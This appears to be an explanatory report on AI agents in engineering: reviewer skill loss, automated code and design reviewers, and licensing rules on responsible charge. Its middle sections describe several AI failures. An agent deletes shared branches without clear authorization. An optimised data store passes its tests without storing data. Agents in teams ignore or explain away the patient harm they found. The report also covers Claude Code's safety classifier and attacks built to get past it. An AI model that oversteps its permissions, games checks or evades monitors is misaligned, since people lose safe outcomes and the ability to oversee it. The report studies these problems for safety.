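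A reviewer could miss an error like the wrongly modelled beam ends in the earlier example. A quick hand estimate would expose it, but someone who has never worked out a bending moment has no estimate to compare with the computer's result. The skill to review work at a high level therefore seems to come partly from having done the detailed work.

Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who still approves the work but can no longer follow it. One survey participant worried about becoming one, saying they became more likely to miss something as their knowledge went stale.

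### How well do people understand code they did not write?

Even an excellent engineer can build up comprehension debt. Two 2026 experiments measured something close to it for programs that people had just produced with AI.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program alone and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, participants only read the description. The researchers then gave participants an unannounced test, asking them to find four errors planted in their own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

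| Program | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking | Share of reported errors that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

Participants missed 20 percent of the errors in programs they had written with AI, compared with 11.5 percent in programs they had written alone. All the programs had passed the researchers' tests before the errors were added, so passing the tests did not show how well participants understood their programs.

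Part of the gap comes from memory. Participants said they found 59 percent of the errors in their own code by remembering what they had originally written, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps much less with mistakes the author made than with errors that appear after the author has finished, so the experiment probably overstates how well people check their own work.

The debt also caused little delay in this experiment. Using AI cut the average programming time from about 25 minutes to under 15, and finding the errors took only half a minute longer. Some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program, but the experiment did not test this.

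An independent reviewer has always started from the bottom row of the table, since a colleague's code is new to them. An author who uses AI to write code also moves towards that row, so their own check gets weaker and the reviewer has nobody to ask who knows the code well.

The move may be larger with an agent than with a chat assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

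Students who used the agent finished sooner and produced more accurate programs. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code, a large effect by convention. All the students then had to extend their programs without the agent. Those who had used it did only slightly better, despite starting from better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension.

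The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file still understood their code less well than the average chatbot user. They answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for the six who let changes through by typing their next request. These seven also knew more about web programming beforehand, so the difference between the two groups may not be due to how they reviewed.

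### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial control rooms and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. It tends to fail in situations the designers did not foresee, so the operator gets the hardest cases. But an operator who no longer runs the plant by hand loses the practice needed to handle those cases and knows less about what the plant has been doing.

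Bainbridge added that early automated plants depended on operators who had once run them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. Engineering may now be in a similar position, since most people reviewing agents' work learned their trade before agents existed.

The comparison has limits. A control-room operator may have only minutes to act, but an engineering reviewer usually has time to look things up, ask a specialist or repeat a calculation. Agents may also eventually handle many of the hard cases better than people. The argument matters most for errors that a reviewer has to recognize before knowing to look anything up.

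It predicts that newcomers who hand a task to a machine will learn less about the task, and that experienced people who stop doing a task will get worse at it. Researchers can test these predictions separately.

### Do people learn less when AI helps?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the first prediction in a randomized trial with 52 software developers. All used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could produce the full solution, and half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

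The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 percent difference (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The difference in quiz scores appeared both among developers with little experience and among those with more than seven years.

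The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing. The researchers attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them. This breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that AI help reduced what these developers learned. The finding also goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where the researchers did the work. But the trial covered one library and lasted about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards. It does not show whether the developers would have caught up after a few weeks of using Trio, or whether months of relying on AI would weaken their general ability to review. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect because they require less thought from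 the user.

Evidence from ordinary practice is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that cohorts differed in how they practised, in a direction consistent with AI help, but it does not establish that AI was the cause.

### Do experienced people lose skill?

The best-known evidence for the second prediction comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland.

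The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool came into routine use with those done without it in the three months after, while the centres still had the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

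This fits Bainbridge's argument, but other explanations are possible. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find, whereas the number of seeded defects in a test is known. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention during the procedures without AI, which would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

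A smaller study of trainees suggests that training with AI can instead improve later independent work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six endoscopists, and those who had trained with AI did better on measures of quality. Six people are too few to settle much, but a tool that marks a growth while the trainee is looking could plausibly teach them what to look for. An agent that returns a finished analysis gives reviewers fewer chances to learn this way.

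Choudhuri and colleagues also cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of clinicians who used an AI system to plan treatments. Early gains in efficiency hid a gradual decline in their expert judgement, which the researchers called "intuition rust".

There is fairly good evidence, at least over short periods, that people learn less about work they delegate. The evidence that experienced people lose skills they already had is much weaker. It also comes from a different profession, where the task was looking at images, so it may not apply to an engineer who checks stress reports and has to judge an argument.

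### What happens to junior engineers?

Junior engineers have usually learned on routine work, such as fixing small bugs, sizing standard beams or updating drawings, with a senior engineer correcting them. Agents can now do much of this work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes a "skill pipeline problem" in software, in which companies hire fewer junior developers and those they hire learn less. A developer whose learning suffered in 2025 would not be expected to do senior architectural work until 2030 to 2035, so a company could neglect training for years before running short of competent reviewers.

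The same could happen in fields that license engineers. US states typically require around four years of experience before licensing an engineer, and that experience has included many hours of calculation. If an agent does the calculations, a young engineer could complete those four years with far less practice at them.

Managers may find it hard to tell who is learning. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students with the chatbot did better on the first task if they knew more about web programming. Among students given the agent, novices produced programs as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood them less well. Records of how professionals use AI may not help either, because they mostly describe people who are already skilled (*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 2026).

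AI can also help people learn. In the Microsoft survey, about 35 percent of the 331 responses mentioned understanding or learning something faster. One developer could start work on an unfamiliar codebase within 30 minutes instead of several days. But the survey asked what AI had newly made possible, which invited reports of gains, and developers can misjudge them. In an earlier trial that the researchers cite, experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had sped them up.

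### Ways to keep the skill

The simplest way for reviewers to keep their skill is to do some of the work by hand. Seven of the participants in Oertel and colleagues' study said they avoid AI when learning something new or working on hobby projects. Another seven ask for code in small pieces, which are easier to understand. Aviation has more experience with this problem. Airline pilots rehearse rare failures in simulators, and in 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, after an analysis found more errors in manual handling. An engineering firm could have juniors do every fifth analysis themselves before seeing the agent's version, though there is no evidence yet on how much practice would be enough.

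Choudhuri and colleagues propose ways for AI to teach developers better. For example, it could point out an error and leave the developer to fix it, or do the incidental parts of a task and leave the developer the parts that build skill. They also suggest that developers explain their own approach before comparing it with the AI's alternatives, which would help keep their judgement independent too.

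Alenezi argues that engineering schools should teach students to specify, delegate and verify work, in stages that preserve their grasp of the fundamentals. He cites a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported superficial learning linked to over-reliance. Nobody has tried his proposed programme as a whole.

Voluntary measures may not last. The students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognized that the agent left them with a weaker understanding but still preferred it. The researchers suggest that an agent could prompt users to think when they paste in a task description unchanged, but they have not tested this.

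Learning may not always take much extra time, however. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, four people who handed all the coding to the assistant finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with. The slower approaches would also look far slower next to an agent that does a day's work in an hour.

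## Can an automated reviewer take the human's place?

If reviewers tire, hurry and lose practice, a machine could check the work instead. On one narrow task, a machine already does better than most people. In the study of paid testers described earlier, an automated checker blocked most of the dangerous commands that the testers approved, and it performed as well late in a session as at the start.

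### How auto mode checks an action

The checker is part of Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, many actions run without being checked. Reading or searching files can't damage anything, and a developer can inspect and undo edits to the project's own files through its version history. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

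The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. For the few actions it flags, the model considers the same information again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent could argue persuasively that a deletion is safe, and the tool output because an attacker could have planted instructions in it. The classifier therefore has part of what an independent check needs, because it does not depend on the agent's reasoning, but it also has less information. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, nothing in the classifier's input shows whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

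The classifier has to decide whether the user authorized the action, not just whether the action would help with the task. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent began deleting branches from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

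In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for two sets of real actions. One contained 10,000 actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The other contained 52 actions in which an agent had overreached, each either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

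The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets through some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

False alarms do less harm here than they would if a person had to review them. Suppose one action in 1,000 is overreaching. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 overreaching ones and about 400 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be mistaken. A person who had to deal with all those alarms might soon stop reading them, but an agent receives the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task.

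Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to get past it, and Anthropic reports that its changes cut the share of attacks the classifier missed from 12 percent to 7. Because the attacks were artificial, neither figure measures how often the classifier misses harmful actions in ordinary work.

### Does auto mode prevent harm in real projects?

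Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

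These percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs in either mode. Imagine 10,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in 20 of each. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 percent (20/317) in manual mode and 2.4 percent (20/833) in auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions there were in each mode or how many it flagged. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

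The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the tester study, though it supports the same conclusion. Both measure auto mode against typical users, many of whom barely read the prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

### Blocking an action is easier than judging a design

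A permission checker compares an action with a set of rules and with what the user asked for, whereas an engineering reviewer has to decide whether a design is right, sufficient and wanted. For the bracket in the earlier example, the reviewer would ask whether the stresses follow from the loads, whether the loads include everything the bracket will carry, and whether the pump should hang on that wall. Auto mode would have let an agent save the faulty bracket report, because writing a file in the project folder does no damage.

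*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why these questions are hard to automate. Any automated check compares the work with written requirements, under some assumptions about the conditions of use. The requirements may leave out something people want, which the paper calls the requirement gap, or the assumptions may differ from the real conditions, which it calls the model gap. The missing load case in the bracket report would be a requirement gap if someone forgot to ask for it, or a model gap if nobody knew that workers stood there.

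In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a program that stores data. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated each value when the test read it. Nobody had written down that a data store must keep whatever its users put in, because any programmer would take that for granted.

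Even a mathematical proof establishes only that a design meets the stated requirements under the stated assumptions. That can be enough for a closed problem, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where an engineer can state the required output exactly and cover every possible input. But if the circuit must also work in a hot engine bay, someone has to decide what temperature it must withstand.

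An AI reviewer may still help with the gaps. Language models contain much general engineering knowledge, and a review by one might well include the question of whether anybody stands on the bracket. But somebody who knows the plant, or goes to look, has to answer that question.

### How well does AI review code?

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real defects in Python projects. They traced each defect to the pull request that introduced it, then gave that request to the AI reviewers and checked whether any comment identified the problem. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found 8.1 percent.

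The researchers also found that 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful in some way, so a team could read them for weeks, find most of them sensible, and not realize how many defects the tool missed. Pereira and colleagues recommend using such tools to assist human reviewers and not to decide what to merge.

Still, these results do not show that people review better. All 174 defects had reached the projects, so any human review had failed to stop them. An automated reviewer that found a third of what people missed would be a useful addition to most reviews. The two strongest systems found nearly half of the defects rated high-severity. The models were about a year old when the results appeared, and current ones may do better.

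AI reviewers did far better on chip designs in Mahmud (2026), *RTLReviewBench*. Mahmud gave 12 models a specification and a small piece of code in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and asked whether the code was correct. The test used 114 designs, each with a correct and a faulty version. Eleven of the models accepted at most 3.5 percent of the faulty versions, and the best model judged about 97 percent of all versions correctly.

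A bigger problem was that the models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct versions, often because they misapplied a rule of the language or added a requirement that was not in the specification. A reviewer that rejects more than half of all correct code will catch most faults, but engineers will soon ignore it.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the gap between a third and 97 percent. Mahmud's models had a complete specification, a short piece of code and a yes-or-no question. The reviewers in CR-Bench had to read a change to a large project and work out for themselves what might be wrong with it. Ordinary review is closer to the CR-Bench task, and it can also go back and forth over several rounds. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that existing review tools missed many defects in multi-round review.

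Mahmud's results also suggest that tests using simple artificial faults may overestimate how well an AI reviewer will do on real ones. On the same 42 designs, the models together missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, each made by changing a single operator.

### Drawings, calculations and schematics

The evidence for physical engineering is thinner, and much of it concerns whether models understand the material, which they must do to check it reliably. *Enginuity* (2026) tested models on diagrams from US military service manuals. The models located 61 to 87 percent of the components, but their answers to experts' questions about the diagrams scored only 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5. *MechVQA* (2026) found that models often answered wrongly about crowded mechanical drawings, partly because they confused spatial relations between the views. Both studies came out in the first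 half of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the newest models.

Calculations pose a different problem because an incorrect one can still run. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) had language models write simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models failed visibly on 9.9 percent of tasks. On another 17.1 percent, the simulation ran but contained a physical or geometrical error that was hard to detect. An automated check that tests only whether a simulation finishes would have passed the simulations in this second group.

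Conventional programs can check some of the results. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that compares deflections, stresses and safety factors with fixed limits. The sag limit for a simply supported beam, for example, is 1/250 of the span, which is 48 millimetres for a 12-metre beam. A program applies this rule the same way every time, however many beams it checks. However, if an agent has entered half the real load, the calculated sag is also halved, and a beam that should fail may pass.

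AI reviewers could do some of the checks that are beyond fixed rules and now need human judgement. In electronics, a conventional rule checker can confirm that a chip's reset pin is connected to something, but not that it is connected to the circuit the manufacturer recommends. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that finds the manufacturer's data sheet for each component and compares it with the schematic pin by pin. This work is tedious because one board may have hundreds of components and a single data sheet can exceed 100 pages.

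AllSpice, which sells the tool, wrote the paper and gives no figures for how many errors the tool finds or how many false alarms it raises. Another vendor argues in Electronic Design's *Can AI Really Review a Schematic?* (2026) that such a tool is useful only if an engineer can trace every conclusion to the schematic and the parts list. That seems right, because otherwise the engineer would have to repeat the review to know whether to trust the tool's conclusions.

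Someone may also need to interpret a correct result. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a proposed system in which a language model would write formal rules for railway signalling data and a mathematical solver would look for violations. A violation can mean that either the data or the rule is wrong. A person would therefore review each rule before the solver uses it, and judge each violation before anyone acts on it.

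### When two checkers make the same mistake

Since no single checker catches everything, it makes sense to use several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors. For two checkers, A and B,

**share of errors both miss = share A misses × share of those that B also misses**

Suppose checkers A and B each miss 20 percent of errors. If their failures are independent, B also misses 20 percent of the errors that A missed, so together they miss 4 percent (0.20 × 0.20). If B misses half of what A missed, together they miss 10 percent. If they fail on exactly the same cases, B catches nothing that A missed, and together they still miss 20 percent. Each checker's own miss rate is therefore not enough to predict their combined miss rate.

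Repeated reviews by the same model are not very independent. Mahmud had three models judge each piece of code five times and took the majority vote for each model. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because all five votes agreed on 93 to 94 percent of the items, including some that the model got wrong. The AllSpice tool runs several copies of its reviewer, then has another agent re-examine their disagreements. This could remove some random errors, but probably not an error that every copy makes.

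Using different models helps more, but not always by much. A majority vote of three models from different companies did only as well as Mahmud's best single model. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) had two models check each other's reading of the test conditions in a satellite-testing system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found most of Qwen-plus's errors, but Qwen-plus found none of DeepSeek's and raised many false alarms.

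The satellite system ended up with several kinds of checks, such as comparing units and physical limits, confirming that each quoted value appeared in the source document, and comparing values with the measurements. No single check stopped all the errors the researchers had planted. The few reading errors that got through were mostly plausible values, which later software would be unlikely to flag.

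Different models can also share a mistake because they work from the same documents. If the specification for the bracket omits the maintenance workers, ten models from ten companies may all approve the design. Krentsel and colleagues argue that more automated reviewers will not solve this, because none of them adds new evidence about what people want or how the product will be used. The UK bridge checks have the same weakness when the approval in principle contains a wrong assumption.

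An AI reviewer can also affect the human reviewer working with it. In Siddique's illustrative model of hazard analysis, an engineer did worse starting from an AI's list than working alone. A team should therefore measure what the human and the tool catch together, not just what the tool catches.

### Agents in teams check less

Many companies now divide large jobs among several agents, and may have them review one another's work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that this can make agents less careful than one agent working alone.

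In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost under $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Either one agent did the whole job, or a coordinator divided it among eight other agents running on the same model.

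The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agents' programs did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the two weakest. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour in one team therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

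Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they discovered the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. On average across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 points more cases than the team's. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

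Ordinary review did not reliably help, whether agents reviewed one another's work, each agent had a separate reviewer, or the coordinator reviewed everything. The researchers also told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

The teams did best when the coordinator wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work and also made one agent responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any part of it. This brought the teams close to the single agent's results in most cases. The document alone gave a modest improvement, apparently by making the agents more cautious, although they did not test the program more often.

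All the models were Anthropic's, and the explanation fitted the news task less well than the sepsis task. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on a bridge or a chemical plant. But those projects also have many parts that must work together, and an agent that reviews only a pump may not notice that the relief valve is too small for it. If the finding carries over, adding more agent reviewers would help less than letting one agent check and fix the whole system.

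### Do better agents make review unnecessary?

An agent that made almost no mistakes would leave a reviewer with little to find. Agents are improving fast, so weak results from a year ago are a poor guide to what they will need. Claude Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch in testing before its November 2026 release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

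FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is a good test of this claim for software because it measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), mentioned earlier, showed that this is a stricter standard than passing automated tests. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers choose the tasks and define what makes a change acceptable, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's own conventions.

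Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, scored 49.1 percent on version 2.0. The benchmark concentrates on difficult tasks, so agents probably do better on routine changes. Scores will probably rise, but for now, a team that merged the best agent's work on hard problems without review would accept a lot of code that the maintainers would have sent back.

The results in theoretical physics favour the agents much more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, most of which would take a leading specialist up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. The researchers first marked several more of its answers as wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and correcting these showed that the model's answer was right in every such case.

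Here, a human reviewer who trusted the official solution would have rejected correct work. On calculations like these, the best agents may already be more reliable than the people checking them. However, the errors were found because a person and a model had each worked out an answer and someone compared the two. This resembles the independent analysis that the UK requires for its most complex bridges. It suggests that an agent could be a valuable independent checker of an engineer's calculations, as well as the reverse.

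The physicists had also done much of the work before the model started, by choosing the problems and turning each one into a precise question with a single answer. Even so, two of the questions left a convention unspecified, and the researchers had to accept more than one answer. An examiner can do that, but only one convention, absolute or gauge pressure, is right for the pressure alarm in the earlier example. The model's one failure was on a question with slightly imprecise information, where it had to work out what was going on, as engineers often do.

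Chandra and colleagues conclude that physicists still have to choose the problems and set the direction. For engineers, the equivalent work includes deciding which loads matter and what the product is for. A score on finished calculations does not measure how well an agent makes these decisions.

Mechanical simulation may be at an in-between stage, where neither a person's answer nor a model's can safely serve as the standard for the other. In the mechanics study described above, the best commercial model found about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself when building the simpler simulations. When the two answers disagree, someone has to find out why, and both may be wrong.

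## Who is responsible for engineering work that an agent did?

In fields that license engineers, the person who sealed a design is responsible if it fails, even if an engineer and an agent both checked it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2024), decided that its existing rules were enough. Licensees may use AI, but they remain responsible for whatever they sign and seal, and they should not use it on a project they aren't already competent to do.

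Responsibility for the result is therefore fairly clear. It is less clear whether an engineer may seal an agent's work at all, because the law requires the engineer to have had responsible charge of it first.

### Responsible charge

The short definition given earlier, direct control and personal supervision, comes from a model law published by NCEES, the national council of US licensing boards. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) goes further in its position statement, *Responsible Charge*. It requires the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion" and either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone has prepared them, without involvement in their development, does not meet this requirement.

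In *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, NSPE's ethics board applied this definition to a dispute between people. A public agency's staff had decided how to repair each section of its underground utility lines, and hired a firm to produce the drawings. The agency then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the design decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the lines. The board concluded that it would be unethical for the engineer to seal the drawings, and suggested that the agency's own engineers do so.

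An engineer who receives a finished design from an agent is in a similar position. In the earlier bracket example, the engineer could read the agent's report carefully and still have made none of the seven decisions behind it. The board's remedy would not help, because no other licensed engineer made those decisions either.

The engineer can avoid this by deciding more at the start, for instance by specifying the load cases, supports and required margin, and approving a plan before the agent runs the analysis. It is less clear whether an engineer can take responsible charge afterwards by treating the agent's design as a proposal and working through each decision again. That is real engineering work, but on a strict reading of NSPE's statement it comes too late.

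### The 1990 ruling on computer-aided drafting

Engineers argued about responsibility for delegated work before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, NSPE's ethics board ruled that a chief engineer at a large firm had acted unethically by sealing plans without checking them in detail. The engineer had relied on the staff because the firm had too many projects and the engineer trusted them. The board interpreted "direction and control" so strictly that an engineer would have had to do all the work personally, and many engineers objected that firms did not operate that way.

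The board relaxed its position in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*, which concerned plans made with computer-aided drafting and design software. An engineer could seal plans that others had prepared under the engineer's direction if they were "checked and reviewed by the engineer in some detail". The board explained that its code should not impose an impossible standard.

The 1990 opinion also contains an early description of automation bias. The board warned that if a system had worked well for engineers before, they might adopt a solution from it that they had neither prepared nor fully understood.

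If many firms start sealing designs that agents produced, engineers may ask the board to relax its position again. Their case would be weaker this time, because last time the chief engineer's staff included other licensed engineers, who could explain their choices and could lose their own licences.

### A checked report and barely checked plans

The board considered AI in Case 24-2, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the supervisor who used to review the drafts had just retired. Engineer A used AI to draft both the report and the plans. The drafting tool for the plans was new to the market, and Engineer A had not used it before.

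Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for phrases that might have been copied. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, although it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

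The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had verified the content, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. It was unethical to seal and deliver them without having maintained responsible charge over the tool and its output.
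3. Engineer A had no general duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it. The board still encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The third conclusion is open to doubt because the board argued earlier in the same opinion that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure.

The board compared an AI tool to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set its guidelines and constraints, challenge its recommendations, and accept the result only after understanding it. The advice is sensible, but an intern might take a week over a design and ask questions along the way, while an agent may finish in minutes without asking any.

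The case also doesn't cover the situation that matters most for agents, a design that AI produced and an engineer then checked carefully. Engineer A carefully checked the report, which mostly summarized material that Engineer A had gathered, but hardly checked the design plans. The board quoted NSPE's rule that later review is not enough, yet it mainly criticized Engineer A for reviewing too little. An engineer who checks every line of an agent's stress analysis therefore can't tell from this opinion whether sealing it would be acceptable. NSPE is also a professional society, so it can't take away a licence as state boards can.

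### Must the engineer be able to do it without AI?

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors sets a more specific test in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Licensees who use AI must control all input data and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". They should also supervise both the work in progress and the final product, and keep detailed records.

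The records matter because the state's rule, as published by Justia, puts the burden of demonstrating responsible charge on the licensee. An engineer who has kept only the agent's final report may struggle to show who decided what.

North Carolina's test makes most sense as a test of competence, like the one British Columbia suggests. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), an advisory that Ontario has also adopted, suggests that engineers consider whether they could have reached the same result by conventional methods. These presumably include ordinary engineering software, since nobody could redo a large finite element analysis by hand. North Carolina can hardly require engineers to reproduce the output exactly, since some AI systems, as the advisory warns, give different outputs even for identical inputs.

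Whether the test is feasible for a long agent run depends on what the engineer needs to reproduce. Suppose that an agent tries 400 layouts for a steel roof and recommends the lightest one that is strong enough. If an engineer needs two hours to analyse each layout with ordinary software, repeating the search would take

400 × 2 = 800 hours

or 20 working weeks. Analysing only the recommended layout would take two hours. The engineer could therefore confirm that the roof is strong enough, but not that it is the lightest of the 400. For public safety, the first is what matters.

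A design for the piping and controls of a whole chemical plant is harder, because no short calculation covers its thousands of linked choices. An engineer might be able to reproduce any one part but never have time to reproduce the whole. The guidelines require only that the engineer be able to reproduce the work, so a firm could formally comply without anyone recalculating anything.

### What other boards have done

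Most other guidance restates existing duties. In a position statement adopted in 2025, NCEES told licensees to independently check AI output before using it and urged state boards to write more specific rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule.

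In an opinion article in the June 2026 issue of NCEES's *Licensure Exchange*, Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes four principles: AI is a tool that engineers must choose and apply properly, technology is moving faster than the law, guardrails are part of the work, and administrative tasks are the safest place to start. The issue advertises the article as "an AI framework for licensure", but it is not NCEES policy. Cornett suggests that investigators ask whether AI was the right tool, used properly, with appropriate oversight and with the licensee accepting full responsibility, rather than whether the licensee used it. She doesn't specify how much oversight is appropriate, which is what an investigator would most need to know.

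Canadian regulators give more detailed guidance. In Alberta, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) tells engineers to treat AI results like those from other software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because an AI tool, unlike a lookup table, may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next.

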